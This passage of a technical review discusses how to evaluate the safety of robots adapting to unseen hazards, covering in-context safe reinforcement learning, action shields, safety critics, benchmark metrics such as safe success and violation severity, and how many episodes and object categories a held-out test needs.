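| Robot J | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
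| Robot K | 30 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both robots end at a cost of 1, and suppose their final returns are equal too. An evaluator who reports only the last two episodes would rate them the same, even though Robot J settles in episode 3 after a total cost of 8 and Robot K settles in episode 7 after a total of 82. The total cost over a fixed number of episodes, which is 14 for Robot J and 84 for Robot K, is also worth reporting because some robots never settle.

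The evaluator has to restore the room between episodes. If the robot breaks the only vase in episode 1 and nobody replaces it, the cost falls to zero in episode 2 even if the robot has learned nothing. As a control, the evaluator can erase the robot's memory after each episode. If the cost still falls, something other than learning is causing it.

### Learning with fixed weights

A neural network usually learns by changing its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed during the test. The network's behaviour changes because its input is a growing record of its observations, its actions and the resulting rewards and costs, including those from earlier episodes in the same room.

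Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost budget $d$ that applies to every test episode separately. Their method, SCARED, trains a network on many tasks and carries the record over from one episode to the next. If $G_k$ is the return in episode $k$, the network learns to maximise

$$\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[G_k]-\lambda\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C_k]-d\big)$$

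The weight $\lambda$ rises as long as the worst episode is over budget. If the budget is 10 and two episodes have expected costs of 14 and 2, the penalty applies to the first episode's excess of 4, and the 8 left over in the second does not offset it. An agent therefore can't make up for a destructive first episode by being careful later.

The network also receives the budget as an input, so a user can change the budget at test time. Moeini and colleagues prove that the method's stable solutions keep to the budget and earn the highest possible return. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will stay within budget in a new room.

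### Obstacles near the centre, then near the edge

One test, SafeDarkRoom, uses a grid, for example 9 by 9 squares with 25 obstacles. The agent starts in the middle and perceives only its own position. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle, which is the only way it can find out where the obstacles are. Two other tests use simulated robots, Point and Car, without the distance sensors they have in Safety Gym.

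Moeini and colleagues object to the usual practice of scattering goals at random and holding some positions out, because an agent can then interpolate between the goals it has practised. They put obstacles and goals mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge at test. If $x$ is a square and $r(x)$ its distance from the centre, the chance that it holds an obstacle follows

$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\propto e^{-\alpha r(x)},\qquad P_{\text{test}}(x)\propto e^{\alpha r(x)}$$

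With $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, training favours a square next to the centre over one four squares from the centre by a factor of about 4.5, and the test favours the outer square by the same factor.

They call this extrapolation and prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as $\alpha$ grows without limit. In practice $\alpha$ is finite, so the split changes how often each position occurs but excludes none. The inner five-by-five block fits only 24 obstacles because the starting square is kept clear, so even a training map with 25 has at least one outside it. The test is still harder than one with randomly scattered positions, but it isn't a strict held-out split.

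In the milder test, two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, have to move at a target speed. Moeini and colleagues tested them at speeds not used in training but within the same range, so the robots could interpolate.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. Its return also rose when the researchers raised the budget. As a stricter check than an average, they also tracked the highest cost of any episode in each test, which stayed close to the budget and rarely exceeded it.

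The alternatives did worse. Safe AD, a network that imitates the logged learning histories of other safe algorithms, was competitive in SafeDarkRoom. With Point and Car, its return improved but its cost didn't fall. With Ant, its cost rose from episode to episode, even though Ant's test is less novel. SafeMeta, which does change its weights during the test, earned higher returns on the speed tasks but didn't reduce its violations.

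All the obstacles in these tests do the same thing and only their positions are new, so an agent can succeed by remembering where it incurred cost. A household robot that relied on the same strategy would avoid the spot by the sink where it spilled the drain cleaner, but might knock the bottle over again after someone moved it to the table. To check for this, an evaluator could move the hazard once the robot's behavior has stabilized and see whether the cost rises again.

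### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's network knows its budget, but nothing stops it from choosing an action likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added such a check to SCARED. Several networks predict how much more cost the agent will incur in the episode if it takes action $a$, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q(a)$. If $B$ is the budget left in the episode and $\pi(a)$ the probability the policy gives the action, the new weight is

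$$w(a)=\pi(a)\,e^{-\max(0,\;\hat Q(a)-B)}$$

The shield then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose the agent has a remaining cost budget of 3 and is equally likely to go left, with a predicted cost of 5, or right, with a predicted cost of 2. The shield multiplies the weight for left by $e^{-2}$, which lowers the probability of going left from 50% to about 12%. For robots with continuous movements, the shield samples eight candidate movements from the policy and reweights those. Like the diabetes shield, it makes dangerous actions unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

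The table compares average cost per episode with and without the shield. The last column comes from a separate analysis in which the researchers varied the budget and counted every episode.

| Environment | Cost, SCARED alone | Cost with shield | Reduction | Reduction, all episodes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 | 47% | 44% |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 | 74% | 74% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | 81% | 81% |
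| Point, from episode 3 | 4.00 | 2.99 | 25% | 2% |
| Car, from episode 2 | 2.95 | 2.37 | 20% | 1% |

The shield also raised the return by 46% in SafeDarkRoom and by 31% with Ant, but the return fell by 39% with HalfCheetah. The shield's predictions were least accurate with HalfCheetah, which may have made it too cautious.

The results for Point and Car show why an evaluation has to include early episodes. Both robots at first incurred more cost with the shield than without it, and the cost reductions of 25% and 20% exclude those episodes. Including them removes almost all of the reduction. The two analyses agree closely in the other three environments, so the early episodes are probably the main reason they differ for Point and Car. The shielded robots did earn more reward early on, which may justify the extra cost if the harm is as minor as a scraped bumper, but not if it is as serious as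 a chemical burn.

The shield's stated goal permits this pattern because Kwon and colleagues require only that the average cost over all test episodes stay within budget. Low-cost later episodes can therefore offset a high-cost first one, which SCARED's limit doesn't allow. They also say that their mathematical result, which limits how quickly the predicted safety margin can shrink from one step to the next, does not guarantee that the agent stays safe over a whole run.

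### Bringing a sense of danger along

In earlier work, researchers tried to reduce the harm of learning a new task by first letting the agent fail where failures were tolerable. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) presented SQRL, which trains a policy and a safety critic on an easy task. The critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. The policy then learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions.

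Let $I(s)$ be 1 if the agent has failed in situation $s$ and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later failures less weight. The agent rejects any action with an estimate above a threshold. If all the actions it samples are over the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

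Unlike the gridworld blocker, which looks one step ahead, this critic can detect delayed harm. How far ahead it can detect harm depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen 16 steps later gets an estimate of $0.9^{16}\approx 0.19$, so a threshold of 0.2 would allow the action.

Srinivasan and colleagues counted how often the agent failed while learning the new task. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s, and about three times as often without a critic. With their method, a robot hand learning to turn a cube further than before dropped it less often than with any other method, but an unconstrained agent became better at the task.

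The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. At 0.2 the agent crossed the bridge, and at 0.05 it walked all the way round the lava.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, every policy the agent tries on the new task stays below the threshold. One assumption is that the critic's training data include every situation and action that will come up later, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a new hazard such as drain cleaner.

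Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA: Offline Meta-RL for Safe Adaptation and Fault Tolerance*, wanted a critic that adjusts quickly when conditions change. (Their method has nothing to do with the robot-arm benchmark of the same name.) They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn another one from little data. If $\theta$ stands for the critic's weights and $L_i$ for its error in environment $i$, one step of learning there gives

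$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Meta-learning looks for starting weights $\theta$ that make the error after this step, $L_i(\theta'_i)$, small on average. The starting weights needn't be good in any single environment, as long as a little data makes them good.

The training data were recordings from environments with different dynamics, such as a walking robot with different joints disabled. The same states were unsafe in every environment, but different movements led to them. For the fetching robot, this is like a worn motor in its arm while the objects in the room stay the same. In new environments, the method cut violations by up to half compared with earlier algorithms.

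Before the critic acts in the new environment, it receives a dataset recorded there that is 10 to 100 times smaller than the training datasets. Luo and colleagues suggest logs of past accidents as a source, which is sensible because those accidents have already happened. But if someone has to cause new accidents in the test environment to collect the data, those accidents should count toward $H$ too. Otherwise an evaluator could make any method look safe by letting its worst episodes happen before the test.

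### Guarantees for tasks like the training tasks

Two papers from 2026 aim for safety throughout adaptation, and both assume that the test task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their agent uses during the test meets the cost limit. They make two more assumptions, that training takes place in a simulator where violations do no harm and that some single policy is safe by a margin in every possible task. For the fetching robot, standing still would usually be such a policy.

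During training, the algorithm collects enough sample tasks that nearly any new task will closely resemble one of them. It learns a good policy for each, plus one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. At test time it starts with the cautious policy and picks the candidate with the highest predicted return. It then runs a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{cautious}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{candidate}}$$

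At the start of each run, the agent picks one of the two policies at random, choosing the candidate with probability $\alpha$. If the observed rewards and costs differ too much from the predictions, it discards the candidate and tries another. Otherwise it gradually raises $\alpha$ towards 1.

The guarantee covers the mixture's average cost, not the cost of each run. Suppose the limit is 1.5, the cautious policy has an expected cost of 0.5, and the candidate, which doesn't suit this room, has an expected cost of 4.5. If the robot follows the candidate in a quarter of runs ($\alpha=0.25$), the average is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.5. The mixture meets the limit, even though the candidate's expected cost is three times the limit.

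The method needs more test data when more sample tasks are required to cover the distribution. If tasks vary in one respect and ten values cover it, ten samples are enough. If they vary in six independent respects that each need ten values, it takes a million samples. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks vary evenly in many respects, as homes probably do.

Their experiment is much simpler. On a 7-by-7 grid, tasks differ only in how often the agent's moves go astray, while the goal and the unsafe squares stay in the same place. In ten test tasks, their method and three others all stayed safe, and theirs lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the others. The researchers leave testing on tasks from a different distribution to future work.

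In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) set a stricter goal than a low average cost. Their agent should avoid every unsafe state with high probability. It tracks its physical state and its belief about which task it is in, and a safety critic uses both to estimate the probability that the agent will never violate a constraint. If that probability is too low for the action the agent was about to take, a second policy trained only for safety chooses the action instead.

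The belief changes by Bayes' rule. If $b(z)$ is the probability the agent gives to task $z$, and $O_z(o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ in that task, then

$$b'(z)=\frac{O_z(o)\,b(z)}{\sum_{y}O_{y}(o)\,b(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all the tasks the agent considers possible. Suppose the fetching robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a bottle is dangerous. Its gas sensor gives a high reading near 80% of dangerous bottles and 20% of harmless ones. After a high reading, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, and the robot has learned something without touching the bottle. Adaptation therefore doesn't always require harm, provided a harmless observation can reveal the danger.

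The exact theory applies to a finite set of tasks. For larger problems, Li and colleagues replace the belief with a network's estimate from recent experience. They tested this on HalfCheetah, which had to run forwards or backwards in one benchmark and match an unknown target speed in the other. Violations stayed near zero in both. An ordinary method with a cost budget also reduced violations, but not to near zero. Each result comes from three training runs.

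The agent in these benchmarks is uncertain about its goal, but it can learn the safety constraint in training because the speed limit is the same in every task of a benchmark. The published curves show test violations as training progresses, not across the successive episodes of a single test, so they don't show how many violations occur while the agent adapts to a new task.

The assumption about the distribution matters most for new hazards. If no training kitchen contained a dangerous bottle, the robot starts with a probability of 0 that this bottle is dangerous. Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the evidence, so the probability remains 0 after any number of spills. A network's estimate might still change in a useful way, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

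## Scoring safety on held-out episodes

After a test, the evaluator has a cost and an outcome for every episode and must summarize them in a few numbers. Which robot looks safest can depend on the numbers they choose.

In a made-up example, three robots each run 100 held-out episodes with a cost budget of 1. Robot L never moves. Robot M moves slowly and fetches the mug in 70 episodes, but in 25 episodes it brushes against a vase for one step. Robot N moves fast and fetches the mug in 80 episodes, but in 20 episodes it hits a vase and drags it for 50 steps. M completes the task without any violation in 65 episodes, and N does so in 60.

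| Measure | L (still) | M (careful) | N (reckless) | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0 | 0.25 | 10 | L, M, N |
| Mean cost above budget | 0 | 0 | 9 | L and M tied, N |
| Violation rate | 0% | 25% | 20% | L, N, M |
| Worst episode's cost | 0 | 1 | 50 | L, M, N |
| Task success | 0% | 70% | 80% | N, M, L |
| Safe success | 0% | 65% | 60% | M, N, L |
| 10 points per success, minus mean cost | 0 | 6.75 | −2 | M, L, N |
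| Task success minus 3 × violation rate | 0 | −5 | 20 | N, L, M |

The last column contains all six possible rankings of the three robots. The two combined scores at the bottom depend on their weights, so an evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the results can determine which robot ranks first.

Each measure leaves something out. M's mean cost of 0.25 could come from 25 light touches or from one episode with 25 unsafe steps. Cost above budget doesn't reflect differences below the budget, and it changes depending on whether subtracting the budget comes before or after averaging. For N, averaging first gives 9, but subtracting the budget in each episode first gives 9.8, because the harmless episodes no longer offset the others.

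The violation rate counts a one-step touch the same as a 50-step drag, so the careful robot comes last. The result for the worst episode depends on how many episodes are tested. With only ten, N would have about an 11% chance of no violations, and adding episodes cannot improve its worst result. Task success does not measure harm. Safe success does not reflect what happens in the other episodes, even though 20 of M's 30 failures involved a violation and none of N's did.

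Publishing the numbers of safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures lets readers calculate the success rate, the violation rate and the rate of safe success. The severity of violations still needs a separate measure.

### Success and safe success

*SafeVLA-Bench* adds eight kinds of safety rule to two existing robot benchmarks without changing their tasks. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, and objects that aren't part of the task must not move more than 5 mm. On LIBERO, fifteen models succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, but each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, each model broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes.

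The table gives results for three of the nine models in the kitchen tasks. Safe success here is the success rate minus the unsafe success rate.

| Model | Success | No violation | Unsafe success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first of the nine models by success and by safe success, but sixth by the share of episodes without a violation. It also has the most unsafe successes. Its sixth place means little because the models in second and sixth place are only 2 points apart, and each rate comes from 900 episodes, with a margin of error of about 3 points. π0 succeeds least often, which is the main reason it has the fewest unsafe successes.

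π0 also had the most severe violations, according to a score that measures how far a robot goes past a limit. If a rule has threshold $\tau$ and a "severe" level $s$, a measured value $x$ above the threshold gets the depth

$$v=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{x-\tau}{s-\tau}\Big)$$

and a value below the threshold gets 0. With a threshold of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. Each episode gets its deepest violation as its score, and the model gets the average over episodes. This distinguishes a graze from a blow, but an episode with one deep violation scores the same as an episode with ten.

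All of these rates depend on the thresholds. Averaged over the nine models, the share of kitchen episodes with no violation was 26% at a threshold of 100 newtons, 49% at 200 and 77% at 500. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. Either the task can't be done without that contact or the rule doesn't suit it, so an evaluator should check that at least one careful reference run can pass.

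Scoring can also end too early. *SafeStage* (2026) divides robot tasks into the stages before, during and after the robot moves the target, and reports that 70.84% of successful episodes were unsafe. For hazards in the final stage, the figure was 82.17% when the instructions included a general reminder to be safe. For example, a fetching robot might hand over the mug but leave a cupboard door open at head height. If the episode ended at the handover, it would count as a success and the safety score would leave out the open door.

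*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports two numbers for each method, measured across 200 episodes. Its "success rate" measures safe success, counting an episode only if the robot reaches the goal with no violations. The other number is the mean total cost per episode. The table covers one of the paper's five tests, in which a simulated household robot has to drive to a target location.

| Method | Safe success | Mean cost |
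|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45% | 13.2 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 |
| VisionCBF, an earlier vision-based safety method | 24% | 1.22 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.44 |

An evaluator who looked only at cost would choose VisionCBF, which completes the fewest tasks safely. Adding the safe completion rate still isn't enough to tell why VisionCBF scores 24%, because a robot that never arrives and a robot that arrives after one small bump both count as failures. The task success rate regardless of safety would distinguish these two cases.

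Publishing results for each environment also lets readers check the summary. Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA, but the five reductions in their results table average about 47%.

### Low cost from confusion

When the objects are unfamiliar, low cost can mean that the robot recognised the danger or that it didn't know what to do. The racing agents, for example, rarely crashed because they hardly drove. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in robot arms doing household tasks. Models with no training on these tasks avoided violations in 78% to 83% of episodes but completed the task in at most 1.8%. In half to four-fifths of the violation-free episodes, the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task.

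Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate $V$ into two factors. If $E$ is the share of episodes in which the arm touches a task object and $V_E$ is the violation rate within those episodes, then

$$V=E\times V_E$$

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched a task object in 41% of episodes and broke a rule in 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of about 22%. After fine-tuning, it touched a task object in 84% of episodes and broke a rule in 21% of those, for an overall rate of about 18%. The overall rate fell only slightly, although the arm had become much safer in episodes where it touched an object. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, the violation rate in such episodes also fell, but the overall rate rose from 17% to 37% because the model touched objects far more often.

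Their definition of activity wouldn't suit every robot. A robot fetching a mug might knock over a vase before it touches the mug, so contact with a hazard also has to count as activity.

Inactivity doesn't always distort the results. In SafeVLA-Bench, leaving out episodes without contact changed the safety rate by at most 3.8 points for any model on any set of tasks. Those models had mostly learned their tasks, whereas a robot facing unseen objects may behave more like the untrained models in ManiGuard.

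A finer correction is to count violations per opportunity. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts an opportunity whenever a safety rule starts to apply, such as when the robot grasps an object that it then has to hold steadily. Across the models tested, failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. A robot that fails at its task may therefore also be dangerous once it starts handling objects.

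This measure is weak because a robot creates some of its own opportunities for violations. If Robot S picks up only the mug in each episode and drops it 10% of the time, it has 0.1 violations per grasp. If Robot T needlessly picks up 20 objects per episode and drops one, it has 0.05. T looks twice as safe per grasp, but it drops ten times as many objects per episode.

Ending episodes early can also lower cost. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot has to find an apple. The original policy failed at a cost of 23, a method that favours actions with low immediate risk ended the episode early at a cost of 3, and the paper's own method reached the apple at a cost of 11. On a fetching task, the low-risk method cut mean cost from 15.1 to 3.0, but success fell from 49% to 31% and episodes shortened from 134 steps to 96. If cost builds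 up evenly over an episode, the shorter episodes account for about a third of the reduction. This estimate is possible because the paper reports episode length alongside cost, violations and success.

Three further results help to separate confusion from caution:

- Success in the same rooms with the hazard replaced by a harmless object that is equally unfamiliar. A cautious robot should do well there, and a confused one should still fail.
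- Progress toward the goal in failed episodes. A cautious robot may get most of the way and stop in front of the hazard, while a confused one may never set off in the right direction.
- The same robot's results on seen objects. If it fails there as well, it never learned the task, and the new objects aren't to blame.

The table applies these checks to three robots with the same violation and success rates on unseen objects. The numbers are again invented.

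| Result | Robot P | Robot Q | Robot R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects, violation rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Unseen objects, success | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Same rooms without the hazard, success | 22% | 85% | 20% |
| Average progress in failed episodes | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Seen objects with hazards, success | 85% | 80% | 20% |

Robot P is confused by new objects, Robot Q is cautious around new hazards, and Robot R can't do the task anywhere. Q may still be reacting to something other than danger, such as the hazard's shape. The control pairs described earlier test for this.

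The comparison with seen objects is valid only if the safety rule stays the same. Peng and colleagues keep the rule fixed and change one thing at a time (the target's colour, the wording of the request, the objects' positions or the background). None of these changes introduces a new category of object.

Tayal and Nambi's tests with new colours show how the success rate helps to interpret a fall in cost. On the driving task, ShieldVLA's mean cost fell from 1.44 to 1.17 when the colours were unfamiliar. Safe success rose from 68% to 70%, so the robot was evidently not just standing still. The small fall in cost may be chance, since cost varied by about 0.23 between training runs. Tayal and Nambi suggest that their safety critic becomes more conservative when it is unsure and steers the robot away from danger. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their design, in which the critic shapes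 the policy only during training.

### Scoring damage to objects

All of these measures depend on someone having listed what counts as unsafe. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, take a different approach by giving every object in the simulation a health score, which starts at 100 and falls as the object suffers damage from force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the damage in one step is

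$$d=\Lambda\,\max(0,\;\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E)$$

where $F_{\parallel}$ is the force that changes the object's motion, as in an impact, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as in squeezing. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind matters for that object, $E$ is the load it can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that. In part of the study, a completion counted as safe only if the health of every object stayed above 95.

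Any object can now lose health, whatever its role, so hitting the cost-free vase in Safety Gym's level 1 would count against the robot, and so would gripping the mug too hard. The score also depends on how severe the damage is, so a chipped vase and a shattered one get different scores.

The researchers tested a version of GR00T without further training. It opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% and did so safely in 8%. The paper gives 30 episodes per task, but every completion rate in its results is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 episodes better. In that case, 4% is a single safe episode, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, still far below the 92% completion rate.

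Some evidence suggests that the health score tracks real damage. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations with little simulated damage and another on demonstrations recorded without health feedback, then ran both on a real robot arm. Unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, occurred in 15% of 20 trials with the first policy and 75% with the second.

Held-out objects are difficult to score because people set the damage settings for each object by hand. An evaluator who adds a new kind of vase has to decide how fragile it is, and a wrong setting makes the robot look safer or more dangerous than it is. Health scores also miss harm that doesn't damage an object. Drain cleaner spilled on a tiled floor might leave every object's health at 100 and still burn the next person who walks across barefoot. A test with chemicals therefore still needs an explicit cost.

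### How many episodes

A robot with no violations in the test may still have a violation rate above zero. If its true rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 200 episodes without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 1.5%. After 20, it is about 14%. A household robot that fetches ten things a day could pass the 200-episode test and still cause around four accidents a month.

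When some episodes have violations, the evaluator needs an interval. SafeVLA-Bench uses the standard Wilson interval. On one group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 67.5% of 200 episodes without a violation, which gives an interval from about 61% to 74%.

Measuring the difference between two violation rates takes even more episodes. If a robot has violations in 5% of 200 episodes with seen objects and 10% of 200 with unseen ones, the difference is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Even a doubling of the violation rate is therefore at the limit of what 200 episodes per group can detect.

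### How many categories

These formulas assume that episodes are independent, but episodes with the same kind of object are not. A robot that doesn't recognise drain cleaner will probably mishandle it in most episodes where it appears.

Suppose the 200 episodes use only four held-out categories, with 50 episodes each, and the robot passes on all four. For a claim about new categories in general, the sample size is four. Treating the four as a random sample, the upper bound on the share of categories on which the robot fails is

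$$1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 53\%$$

The per-episode bound can be very misleading here. If a robot always causes harm with one category in three and never with the rest, the chance that four random categories are all safe is $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%. About one evaluator in five would therefore record 200 clean episodes and report a violation rate below 1.5%, when the true rate is 33%.

| Held-out categories, all passed | Upper bound on the share the robot fails |
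|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Tayal and Nambi's colour test has the same limitation. It uses 200 episodes for each new colour but only three new colours, so even if none of them caused trouble, the upper bound on the share of colours that do would be 63%.

Most robots don't fail completely on one category and pass completely on another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes with the same category, and each category has $m$ episodes, then $n$ episodes in total are worth about

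$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.2$, 200 episodes spread over 4 categories are worth about 19, and the same 200 spread over 40 categories are worth about 111. The evaluator gets nearly six times as much information from the same amount of simulation, at the price of preparing 36 more categories.

Running only a few episodes per category makes it harder to tell which categories are dangerous. A robot that causes harm in 20% of its episodes with drain cleaner has a 33% chance of causing none in five episodes. Five episodes per category are enough to estimate the average violation rate over many categories, but finding the dangerous ones takes more episodes with each.

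The bound of 53% also holds only if evaluators choose the test categories at random. They tend to choose objects for which they already have good 3D models, and those are often common household things that resemble the training objects. If they do, the true share of failures could be higher than 53%. Drawing the categories at random from a published list avoids this, though the result covers only the kinds of object on the list.

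Training runs need the same treatment, because two robots trained in the same way can differ. Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA three times in each environment, and its safe success varied by 3 to 5 points. Ten thousand episodes with one trained robot can give a precise estimate of that robot's safety, but estimating the training method's safety takes several training runs. Similarly, testing a claim about new categories requires many categories, not just more episodes with the same four.

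### What a report on a held-out test should include

Other researchers can judge a split only if they know how the evaluator made it and what the robot did on both sides of it. They need:

- the full list of object categories and instances in training and in the test, with the role of each
- how the evaluator chose the held-out categories, and from what larger list
- what is known about the objects in the model's pretraining data
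- the number of held-out categories, instances, layouts, episodes per category and training runs
- the cost rule, with its thresholds, its budget and the moment when counting stops
- the placement rules, the share of rooms discarded, and the cost of a hazard-blind policy in the training and test rooms
- the counts of safe and unsafe successes and failures, with mean cost, worst cost and episode length, separately for seen and unseen goals and hazards
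- results in matching rooms without the hazard
- results for each held-out category, and confidence intervals that treat the category as the unit when the claim is about categories
- whether the robot could learn during the test and, if so, its cost in every episode from the first
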